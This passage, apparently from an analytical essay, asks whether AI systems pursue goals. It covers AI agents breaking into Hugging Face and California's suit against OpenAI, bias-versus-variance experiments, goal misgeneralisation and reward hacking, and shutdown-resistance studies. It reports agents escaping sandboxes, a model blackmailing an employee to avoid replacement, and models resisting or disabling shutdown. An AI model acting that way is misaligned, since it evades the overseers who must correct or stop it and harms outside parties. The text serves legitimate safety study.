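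| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

The six-week delay achieves so little because it postpones one large training run while Anthropic's staff keep finding better methods with help from the models they already have. The waiting period affects the loop itself, because it temporarily keeps each new model from working on its successor. Lifland and colleagues think their model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay, and they describe the figures for the longer waiting period as highly uncertain.

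Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining may be worthwhile even if it hardly postpones dangerous capabilities, provided the company uses the time to fix something. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does. One reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably reveal it if that were true.

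Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much correction is still necessary. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small, and he considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the optimistic part more than he argues for it. Lifland and colleagues expect making the risk that small to take many years of slowdown. The United States does not have a lead of many years over China, so they want an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement.

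## The view that AI has no purposes of its own

Some critics think it is misleading to ask what an AI system is after, because it has no purposes of its own. When a stray bullet hits a bystander, people blame whoever fired it. On this view, AI systems likewise carry out what people have set in motion, so whoever launched them is to blame for any harm. Those people could be to blame, however, even if AI systems do have purposes of their own.

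### Software that tries every route

Deven Desai, who teaches business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that only humans go rogue. Desai's article *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), on the science website Mapping Ignorance, followed several months in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into other organisations' computers. The New York Times had described one of these attacks, on the AI platform Hugging Face, as the work of bots "going rogue". Desai objects that such language suggests the companies could have done little to control their agents. Computer scientists have known for decades that if people give software a goal without specifying what it may do, they should not be surprised when it tries every possible way to reach that goal.

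The name comes from the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and starts what looks like a game of nuclear war. The computer keeps playing to win after he tries to stop, and works out the launch codes for real missiles one character at a time. It has no ill will toward anyone. The generals can't unplug it because the computers in the missile silos would register the loss of contact as the destruction of headquarters and launch the missiles.

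The film supports Desai's point about malice, but a machine that tries codes until it finds the right one is not much like a bullet. Suppose that each route to some forbidden result has a 99% chance of being closed, independently of the others. A shell has only one route, so it gets through 1% of the time. Software that can try N routes gets through with probability

1 − 0.99ᴺ

which is 63% for 100 routes and over 99% for 500. Desai is right that people should set limits. But if software really does try everything, the limits have to be far more complete than whatever stops a shell.

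A barrier is more useful if it closes many routes at once. In the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software engineering already provides such barriers, and that they are arguably stronger than the ways the law disciplines a human agent. In much software, a client requests something and a server decides whether to provide it. If a bank's server refuses all transfers above $500, a shopping agent can't make a larger one however it words the request, whereas an employee who has promised not to spend more than $500 can still spend more and face the consequences later.

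Such a barrier works whatever the agent wants, and even if it wants nothing, but only if the server has no faults that the agent can find. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had bypassed the controls separating them from the internet, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Desai could fairly answer that the company should have built a better barrier, but building one that will withstand a search differs from building a wall behind a shooting range.

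No one can list every limit in advance. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, note that both computer science and law recognise this problem, called under-specification. People who hire an estate agent don't tell the agent not to burn down the house opposite to improve the view. The law fills such gaps with general duties, and human agents mostly know what their clients would object to. An AI agent needs an equivalent from its training or from external restrictions.

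### Plots with momentum

Ken Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) reach a similar conclusion through a more philosophical argument in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*. Archer works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra studies computer science and AI alignment at Oxford. They deny that the Hugging Face attack, or a case in which an Anthropic model blackmailed an employee to avoid replacement, is evidence of rogue AI, though they do think AI poses risks.

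On this view, the machine that people fear is a contradiction, because it is supposed to be intelligent enough to handle any situation yet so literal-minded that it would ruin the world to carry out a harmless request. Chess programs are that literal, but their goal never changes and they only encounter legal positions. A general intelligence has to cope with situations that its makers didn't foresee. People do this partly by asking whether a plan still makes sense. When a plan keeps failing, they can treat each failure as another obstacle or conclude that the plan was bad. Stepping back in this way also makes them responsible for the plan, which until then was somebody else's.

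Archer and Suhendra call language models "plot extenders" because a model continues a story begun by earlier text, following the story's "internal momentum", and can never find the story itself absurd. Giving a model tools or a body would not by itself change this. The incidents therefore show the limits of the models' generality.

The contradiction disappears if we stop calling the machine people fear a general intelligence. A system could be very good at breaking into computers and persuading people, but bad at noticing that its instructions had become absurd. Archer and Suhendra's own reading of the Hugging Face attack implies that something like this already exists in a milder form. Reflecting on its goals wouldn't guarantee that a system behaves well, since a burglar can think hard about whether burglary is worthwhile and decide that it is.

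For the argument to be reassuring, a system that doesn't question its goal must also be less dangerous. This is partly true, because such a system won't decide on reflection that it would rather do something else, and so won't rebel. It may also waste effort on hopeless plans. But it will pursue a mistaken goal as readily as a sound one. The clinic scheduler that was scored only on treatment hours did damage because it couldn't assess whether treatment hours were the right measure.

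In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. An AI that only continues the plot it is given might well have passed the warning on without questioning it.

"Momentum" is a misleading word for what a language model does. A shell in flight doesn't respond to instructions, but what a model writes next depends on all the text before it, including the latest line, so a user who types that the job is cancelled may change the model's output at once. But if the text so far reads like a thriller about a machine with enemies, a plausible next step is for the machine to threaten one of them. If the model has access to email, it can send the threat, and the recipient is in no less danger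 even if the model was only continuing a story.

Models sometimes appear to question their instructions, for example when a coding agent reports that the tests it has to pass contradict what the user asked for. Archer and Suhendra could reply that the objection was just the next step in the plot. They may be right, but then the kind of questioning they have in mind makes no difference to behaviour. It might still affect whether a model can be responsible for anything, but it wouldn't affect how dangerous the model is.

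### Whether a torpedo has a purpose

Philosophers argued about whether behaviour is enough to make something purposeful long before language models existed. In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow classified a homing torpedo as purposeful. Richard Taylor attacked their definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950).

One of Taylor's complaints was that the 1943 definitions covered too much. The three had defined behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, so a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. This objection is correct but minor, since such an object is passive and the classification excludes it at the first division. A more serious problem is that an observer can call almost any result the goal. If a driverless car rolls down a hill with its engine running and stops against a tree, it ends in a definite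 relation to the tree, but the tree was not its goal. The 1943 wording gives no good way to exclude this case, but the causal test from *Discovering Agents* does, because the car would not have found another way to the tree if somebody had changed the slope.

Taylor also showed that one can describe negative feedback without mentioning a goal, as a process in which the effects of a thing's behaviour act back on it and oppose whatever it is doing. In a torpedo, sound from a ship reaches a sensor, which moves the rudder, which changes how the sound reaches the sensor. This causal account is complete, but it doesn't show that the torpedo has no purpose. A physiologist could describe a person picking up a pencil in the same way, and the person would still be trying to pick it up.

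Taylor's best-known objection is that people can pursue things that don't exist. Someone can grope in the dark for matches when there are none in the room, so the purpose of the groping can't be a relation to the matches. The objection succeeds against the 1943 definition, in which a goal is a relation to another object or event, but it doesn't distinguish people from machines. A homing torpedo that finds no ship may circle and search, and an AI agent looking for a missing file may check one folder after another. In each case, we can say what the machine is looking for by describing what would make it stop.

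Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same journal that year. They deliberately used words such as "purpose" for machines because they thought science had to study people and machines by the same methods. They asked readers to imagine a car that follows a man down a road to run him over. The analysis of the car's behaviour would be much the same whether it was driven by a person or by sensors and mechanical controls. This is plainly right for the man on the road, who has the same reasons to jump behind a wall in either case, but it is not enough for a judge, because a human driver could be guilty of attempted murder and the controls could not.

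They also complained that Taylor had not explained what he meant by purpose. Taylor admitted this in his rejoinder and said that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something in the future, whether or not the agent feels that desire, and a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. The belief need not be conscious. Someone whose chair collapses believed that it would hold, even if they had not thought about it.

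This account excludes the torpedo, which has no belief about what turning its rudder will achieve. If its wires were crossed, as in the earlier example, it would keep steering the wrong way forever. The account doesn't so clearly exclude a chess program. If a belief can be as tacit as trusting a chair to hold you, the program's predictions and scores come fairly close to beliefs and desires. Taylor wanted to separate people from machines, but his account may instead separate machines that only correct their errors from machines that plan.

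Taylor also suspected that nobody could identify a machine's goal without implicitly relying on the goals of its makers. This is plausible for a torpedo, since we know what torpedoes are for. It is less plausible for the click-maximising recommender system that came to influence people's opinions, because its designers never had the goal of influencing them.

### Having a purpose and serving one

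The philosopher Hans Jonas thought the theory of feedback had confused having a purpose with serving one. In *A Critique of Cybernetics* (1953), he argued that sensing and moving are not enough for purpose, even when a feedback loop joins them. An animal hunts because it has needs, and it will die if they go unmet. A torpedo has something like senses and muscles, but it only serves the navy's purpose, because nothing is at stake for the torpedo whether it hits the ship, misses it or rusts in a warehouse.

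Jonas's argument holds for torpedoes, and it explains why nobody would think of punishing one. It's harder to say whether it holds for every possible machine, because Jonas tied purpose to the needs of living bodies without showing that nothing else could give a thing a stake in what happens. But having needs is a poor guide to how dangerous something is. Stockfish beats every human chess player without having any, and a tapeworm's needs don't enable it to outwit anyone. Omohundro's chess-playing robot could likewise resist being turned off without minding it.

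Jonas's distinction is also hard to apply when a machine does something that nobody wanted. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face. Xinhua reports that, according to Hugging Face's own investigation, the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. A fault usually makes a machine worse at what it is doing, but these agents were doing something difficult rather well, so it is hard to see them as a faulty machine that served the test's purpose badly. Even if they had no purpose of their own, the purpose they served was in no useful sense OpenAI's.

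### What a stray bullet implies

Someone who fires into the air in a crowded town and kills a stranger is at fault for risking other people's lives. This is true even though the bullet had no purpose and the shooter had no target and did not know whom the bullet would hit.

An AI developer may know even less than the shooter, who at least knows roughly what bullets do. If an agent reaches its goal by a method nobody had thought of, the developer could say that no one can be blamed for failing to predict it. Two British cases show when courts have imposed liability for harm that came about in an unexpected way. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody could have predicted burned him badly. The House of Lords found the workmen's employer liable, because burns from a lamp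 were foreseeable even if the explosion wasn't. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), the employer was not liable when a factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later because of a reaction that nobody then knew about.

So the developer usually needs to have foreseen the kind of harm, but not the exact way it came about. If a company knows that its agents look for weaknesses in computer systems, a break-in by a new method is like the explosion in the manhole. If an AI system caused a kind of harm that nobody had imagined, that would be more like the vat. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn would create a "responsibility gap", because their makers could not in principle predict their behaviour and it made no sense to blame the machines. This is a bigger problem for blame than for compensation, since in many countries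 someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the harm it does even after taking every reasonable care.

The tiger also shows that an owner can be responsible for an animal that has purposes of its own. Similarly, employers often have to pay for harm done at work by their employees, who also have purposes. Desai can therefore be right that companies are responsible for their agents even if the agents pursue goals. People who worry about agents pursuing goals can agree, since explaining how an agent got out of a test doesn't excuse whoever ran the test.

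It can be harder to say who launched an AI agent than who fired a gun. A gun has a maker, a seller and a shooter, while an AI agent may have one company that trained the model, another that connected it to tools and a user who gave it a task. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes how the legal scholar Herbosch would fit such cases into existing law. Herbosch would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, and compares the difficulty of proving what caused the harm to a familiar one in medical malpractice. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, want discussions of catastrophic risk to pay more attention to how AI is built into society and less to the worst possible outcome. This is good advice for assigning responsibility, because someone decided to give the agent its tools and access, but it doesn't help us estimate how bad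 the outcome could be.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face case is simpler, because OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and designed the test. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the company on 16 November 2026. He told reporters that he rejected passing the blame to machines (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He compared AI to a car or a toy, which nobody may build or test without proper safeguards if it can hurt people (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

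In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the next paragraph, it says the models "do not behave predictably" and often take destructive or deceptive actions to complete their tasks.

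These two statements can both be true, as in the manhole case. Someone who opens a tiger's cage can't predict where the tiger will go but can predict that it may hurt somebody. The state claims that OpenAI knew its models would look for harmful ways to finish a task, and so could foresee an attack without foreseeing the method. The suit therefore relies on the models searching for ways to finish a task, although the state mocks the idea that they went rogue. If the models had been more like shells, OpenAI could more easily have argued that it had no reason to expect them to get past the barrier.

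The state's strongest evidence of foreseeability would be earlier warnings. The Attorney General's Office alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped from the test environment and were misusing other organisations' computers. It also alleges that the company deliberately left out safeguards that its public models have. Leaving them out can be reasonable, because a test of what a model can do is less informative if the model refuses to try, but it makes the barrier around the test more important. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, a careful developer would have expected another escape by the eightieth, even if the first was a surprise.

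The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. This differs from an ordinary negligence claim, in which a victim seeks compensation for carelessness. Xinhua reports that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalties would total only $400,000, but it might count differently, for instance by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to end the practices, which could affect how the company tests its next models.

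OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. The company also said that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI could have foreseen it, though the suit may still look unfair for singling out one company. The problem's being common also doesn't settle whether OpenAI took enough care. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

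## Whether AI errors scatter or lean one way

If a failing AI system pursues the wrong goal, its errors should lean in one direction, like shots from a marksman aiming at the wrong target. If its errors scatter instead, the system can still do damage, but the errors are less likely to build on one another. Researchers can measure part of this difference in today's models by giving a model the same task many times.

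### Two shooters

Suppose one shooter always hits 3 cm to the left of the centre. Another lands 3 cm to the left or 3 cm to the right at random. Both miss by 3 cm every time, so for both the average squared miss is 9. Statisticians split this number into two parts:

mean squared miss = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance from the centre of the target to the average position of the shots. Variance is the average squared distance of the shots from that average position. The first shooter has a bias of 3 cm and no variance, and the second has no bias and a variance of 9. A third shooter alternates between 5 cm left and 1 cm left. The average shot lands 3 cm left and each shot is 2 cm from that average, so the squared bias is 9 and the variance is 4. These add up to the mean squared miss, which is (25 + 1) / 2 = 13.

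Averaging nine of the second shooter's shots cuts the variance from 9 to 1, but the first shooter's average is still 3 cm to the left after a million shots.

Voting on answers, like averaging shots, can cancel scattered errors. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong answers. The right answer is the most common one, so a vote among enough attempts will choose it. If the whole 60% goes to one wrong answer, the vote will choose that answer instead, although the model is right just as often.

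### The "Hot Mess" experiments

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of error will dominate as AI becomes more capable. They define a model's error-incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The shooter whose shots always land left scores 0, the one whose shots land on either side scores 1, and the third scores 4/13, or about 0.31. On a multiple-choice question, bias is roughly a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is a tendency to change answers.

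The researchers gave each task to a model at least 30 times. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. The tasks included hard science questions from the GPQA test, general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test, and 500 repairs to real software. The researchers also asked questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to disconnection. On one of these, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers almost every time.

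The clearest result was that errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Questions that need more reasoning are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were correct about as often as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Scatter made up a smaller share of their remaining errors on easy questions and a somewhat larger share on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. As these models grew, their consistent error (bias) fell faster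 than their scatter (variance), so scatter made up a larger share of the error that remained.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions in groups, the variance was inversely proportional to the group size and the bias did not change. Their largest groups had 32 answers, which left about 3% of the original variance.

In a summary on Anthropic's website, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", and the plant melts down. They make an exception for bad goals that developers train into a system by mistake, where a better system's errors vary less but still lean the same way. For example, a clinic scheduler that perfectly maximized a score that ignored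 cleaning would ruin the clinic in the same way every time.

### A larger share of a smaller error

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the multiple-choice data and found that error-incoherence can rise just because a model becomes more accurate. When each answer is a single letter, the measure is roughly the number of times a model departs from its most common answer, divided by the number of times it is wrong. A model that gets every question right in 8 of 9 attempts scores 1, the maximum, because every error differs from its most common answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 8 of 9 attempts and the right answer in the other scores 0.125.

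Suppose a small and a large model each try ten questions ten times.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it always gives the same wrong answer | 4 | 1 |
| Other questions | 6, right in 8 of 10 attempts | 9, right in 9 of 10 attempts |
| Wrong answers in 100 attempts | 52 | 19 |
| Departures from its usual answer | 12 | 9 |
| Error-incoherence, roughly | 12/52 = 23% | 9/19 = 47% |

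The large model changes its answer less often than the small one, but its score is twice as high. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, Graham and colleagues tried four other measures, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. In each of three model families, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest. So it is misleading to say larger models are less consistent. Scatter may still make up a larger share of their remaining error, which is what Hägele and colleagues' formula measures.

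This objection does not explain the result about long reasoning. Models are less accurate on questions that take them longer, which should lower the score if anything. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests instead that a short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of the answers, while a long one could justify any of them. The scatter would then come from the questions rather than from models losing track of their reasoning. The published experiments don't rule this out.

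Newer models rarely contradict themselves on simple questions. Graham and colleagues asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, the same 175 questions 20 times each. They chose questions with one clear reading and either high stakes or an obvious answer, such as whether someone who has had four beers may drive home. On average, the models took the equivalent of 1.06 incompatible positions per question. But the questions were short and most of the models answered with reasoning turned off, so the experiment can't show whether newer models still scatter on long tasks.

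### Wrong answers and wrong goals

In the online post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that Hägele and colleagues treat a lack of ability as if it were a tendency to pursue something else. A wrong answer to a chemistry question usually shows what a model doesn't know and is little evidence of its goals, just as a beginner's wild shots don't show which target the beginner would choose. RobertM adds that a very capable system might make almost no errors and still score close to 1, because nearly all of its small remaining error was variance. Such a system could still pursue a goal effectively.

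Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an author of the paper, replied that such a system would be much less worrying than one whose errors leaned one way, because any unintended goal it pursued would vary between copies and over time. He also trusts measured trends more than thought experiments to predict the errors of superintelligent systems. Another author conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, and suggested the narrower name "cross-sample error-consistency".

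RobertM also complained that the paper assumes away AI systems that hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such systems would show up as bias, since they would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. This is true only if the tests include situations in which a system acts on its hidden aims. If it answers every test question correctly, its bias and variance are both zero. The experiments are good evidence about how models from 2025 got hard tasks wrong, but weak evidence about what a more capable system would pursue.

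Models that misbehave don't necessarily have a stable goal. Graham and colleagues tested a model trained to write insecure code, which earlier researchers had found to behave badly in many unrelated ways. It took the equivalent of about 2.4 incompatible positions per question, and when they asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. In one answer it wanted power, and in another it wanted to make the world a better place. The narrow training may have caused this inconsistency. When they trained other models on politically slanted answers about economics, they found that mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency. A model that picked up a bad goal during broad training might therefore be more consistent than these.

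### Mistakes that repeat

Some errors recur every time a model answers the same question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models factual questions and, whenever a model answered wrongly, drew 15 more answers from it. They call an error self-consistent if all the answers mean the same thing. From the smallest models (1 to 3 billion parameters) to the largest (about 70 billion), scattered errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased, so a growing share of the errors leaned one way. This fits Hägele and colleagues' results for easy questions.

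A popular way to catch a model's errors is to ask the same question again and distrust answers that change. Tan and colleagues tested this method on Llama 3.1-8B with science questions. It ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 88% of the time when the errors were scattered, but only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

Reasoning can make wrong answers agree more. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two sizes of Qwen3 with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the model's parameters the same. On 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers by the smaller model to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. Agreement rose in all ten comparisons, across five sets of problems. Hägele and colleagues found more scatter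 with longer reasoning than with shorter, whereas Althoubi compared reasoning with none. Both results can hold if some reasoning rules out careless answers and a great deal of it leads to new wrong answers.

Repeated errors weaken the case for voting. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) explains that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, more attempts only reinforce the wrong vote. However, Althoubi found a compensating benefit of reasoning, which reduced the share of problems the model got wrong more than half the time from 37% to 14%, leaving fewer on which the vote could go wrong.

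Voting among different models should help more, but only if they make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, compared with 91% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. But Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model repeated an error. The format probably explains part of the difference, since a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options.

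### The coin at the end of the level

All these errors are wrong answers, and a repeated wrong answer may reflect only a false belief. The classic example of an AI system skilfully pursuing the wrong thing comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained an agent to avoid enemies and obstacles and reach a coin. The agent started at the left of each level, and during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "run to the end" therefore earned the same reward, and the agent could not learn from training which one its developers meant.

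When the researchers then moved the coin, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for something its developers did not intend. The researchers distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The reward had been correct in every training level, so nobody could have found the fault by checking the scores.

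Errors that lean one way do not by themselves show that a system has a goal, since a gun with bent sights also misses consistently to one side. The test, as with the mouse on the ice, is whether the system adapts when conditions change. The CoinRun agent adapted to some extent, because it reached the end of levels with different obstacles, but it may have learned only to keep moving right.

Developers can correct this lean by varying the training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. But someone has to notice what the training levels have in common, and a few exceptions may not be enough. If the coin is somewhere else in one level out of 100, an agent that ignores it still gets its reward in the other 99, so training corrects it only weakly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization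 via Minimax Regret* (2025) concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so an agent that runs past coins gets more levels with the coin in the middle.

### When the answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them, with option A always correct. They also trained the same models on those questions with the options shuffled. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

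After the shuffled training, Llama 3.1-8B got 82% of the test questions right and chose A 26% of the time. After the training in which A was always right, it chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, not far above the 25% that always choosing A would score on average. Some models had kept their ability to solve the problems. A second AI model judged Qwen2.5-3B's written reasoning and found that on 66% of the test questions the reasoning supported the right answer but Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong option, usually A. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, gave 19%.

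The habit of choosing option A spread to questions unlike those in training. Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful option and honest work. The model chose the harmful option in 84% of 50 attempts when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Anyone who saw only the first arrangement might have wrongly concluded that the model preferred harm.

The experiment shows that a language model can learn a consistent wrong target even when every reward is correct. But choosing A involves hardly any planning, and a perfect link between position and correctness is rarer in real training. The models were also small and old, and the two largest Qwen2.5 models mostly did not learn to do this.

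Retraining on shuffled options removed the bias toward A in some models but not others. In Qwen2.5-3B, the figure fell from 66% to under 1%. Two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A on about 84% of general-knowledge questions after retraining. Testing a retrained model only on the kind of question used to correct it may therefore miss bias that remains on other kinds.

### Preventing accidents and correcting the target

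Scattered errors can be handled with the methods engineers use against accidents. If an agent slips on 1% of its steps, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a slip. A check that catches nine slips out of ten raises this chance to 90%. Second opinions and backups help too. But Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging several attempts is often impractical for agents, because they usually can't undo their actions and try again.

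*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that many scattered errors happen because a model loses track of something it read much earlier, such as a safety instruction. Researchers could test this on current models by repeating the instruction just before the decision and seeing whether the errors disappear.

A lean becomes more serious when many copies of a model are running. A thousand shots that each land 3 cm left have a net error of 3,000 cm, while a thousand that land 3 cm left or right at random typically have a net error of about 95 cm. Similarly, if a company's agents all slightly favour one supplier, the effect adds up, whereas random preferences largely cancel. Some scattered errors also add up, such as when a thousand agents each delete a different file by mistake.

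Since copies share a lean, developers have to change what the system aims at, by fixing the score or varying the training. They then have to test it in conditions where the intended goal and the likely substitutes lead to different behavior. Testers could have run the CoinRun agent a million more times with the coin at the end of the level without finding its lean, but a few runs with the coin in the middle were enough. Once testers find such conditions, a lean is easier to spot than scatter because it shows up in nearly every run. By contrast, an agent that makes a disastrous error at random once in 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without one.

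## What AI systems do when they are obstructed or corrected

Giving a model the same task many times shows whether its errors tend in one direction, but not whether it would look for another route if the first were blocked. To find that out, researchers have to obstruct it. They have announced a shutdown before a model had finished its work, and threatened to replace a model with a newer one. In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally did something similar when it gave agents impossible tasks.

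### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems. A model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the model received a notice that running the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

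Nobody had told these models whether allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the mathematics. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Explaining that it should comply even if this interrupted its task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when Palisade wrote that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". Unlike a shell, these models could get round an obstacle. They also responded to instructions, which neither a shell nor a torpedo can do, and one sentence almost entirely stopped two of them from resisting.

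Thorstad considers this weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake, because the models had no chance to do significant harm, the study used a single task, and mostly Grok 4 resisted once the instructions were clear. That is a fair conclusion about catastrophes, but o3 and GPT-5 resisted nearly every time when the instructions didn't mention shutdown, and people who set an agent to work don't usually mention it.

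Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| What the model knew about the shutdown | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No warning before the notice appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown notice might appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying took priority over everything else | 100% |
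| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| No warning, but the notice came after it had finished the task | 100% |

The 7% is less serious than it looks, because the team counted any other action as a failure to comply, and the model often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. With the simple warning, it failed to comply in 16% of runs, and in some of these it tried to disable the shutdown. Whenever it failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or at least not losing its progress.

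The last row helps to show whether models resist shutdown to finish their problems or to keep existing. A model with only the first aim would have no reason to resist once the problems were finished, while a model with the second would have as much reason as before. Gemini complied every time after finishing its problems, and so did o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

Google DeepMind concluded that unclear instructions had caused the resistance, and that the experiment pointed more to a risk of accidents than to models pursuing their own goals. The team didn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. After a thousand runs without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3% but not necessarily zero, and Palisade Research's clarified wording worked less well when the team tried it. In February 2026 Palisade published a demonstration in which an AI model resisted shutdown while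 controlling a robot. Explicit instructions again reduced the resistance but did not end it in simulated trials.

One reader of the DeepMind post objected that the team had explained away what people worry about. The reader argued that if a model avoids shutdown to finish a task, staying on has become an instrumental goal, even if clear instructions can still override it. Another commenter replied that this was a narrow case that depended on the task, and that it gave no extra reason to think training had made models generally inclined to preserve themselves.

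The experiments support the second commenter's view, at least for 2025 models. But the narrow reason to resist lasts as long as the task, which is a few minutes for a page of mathematics but could be years for an agent asked to run a business.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

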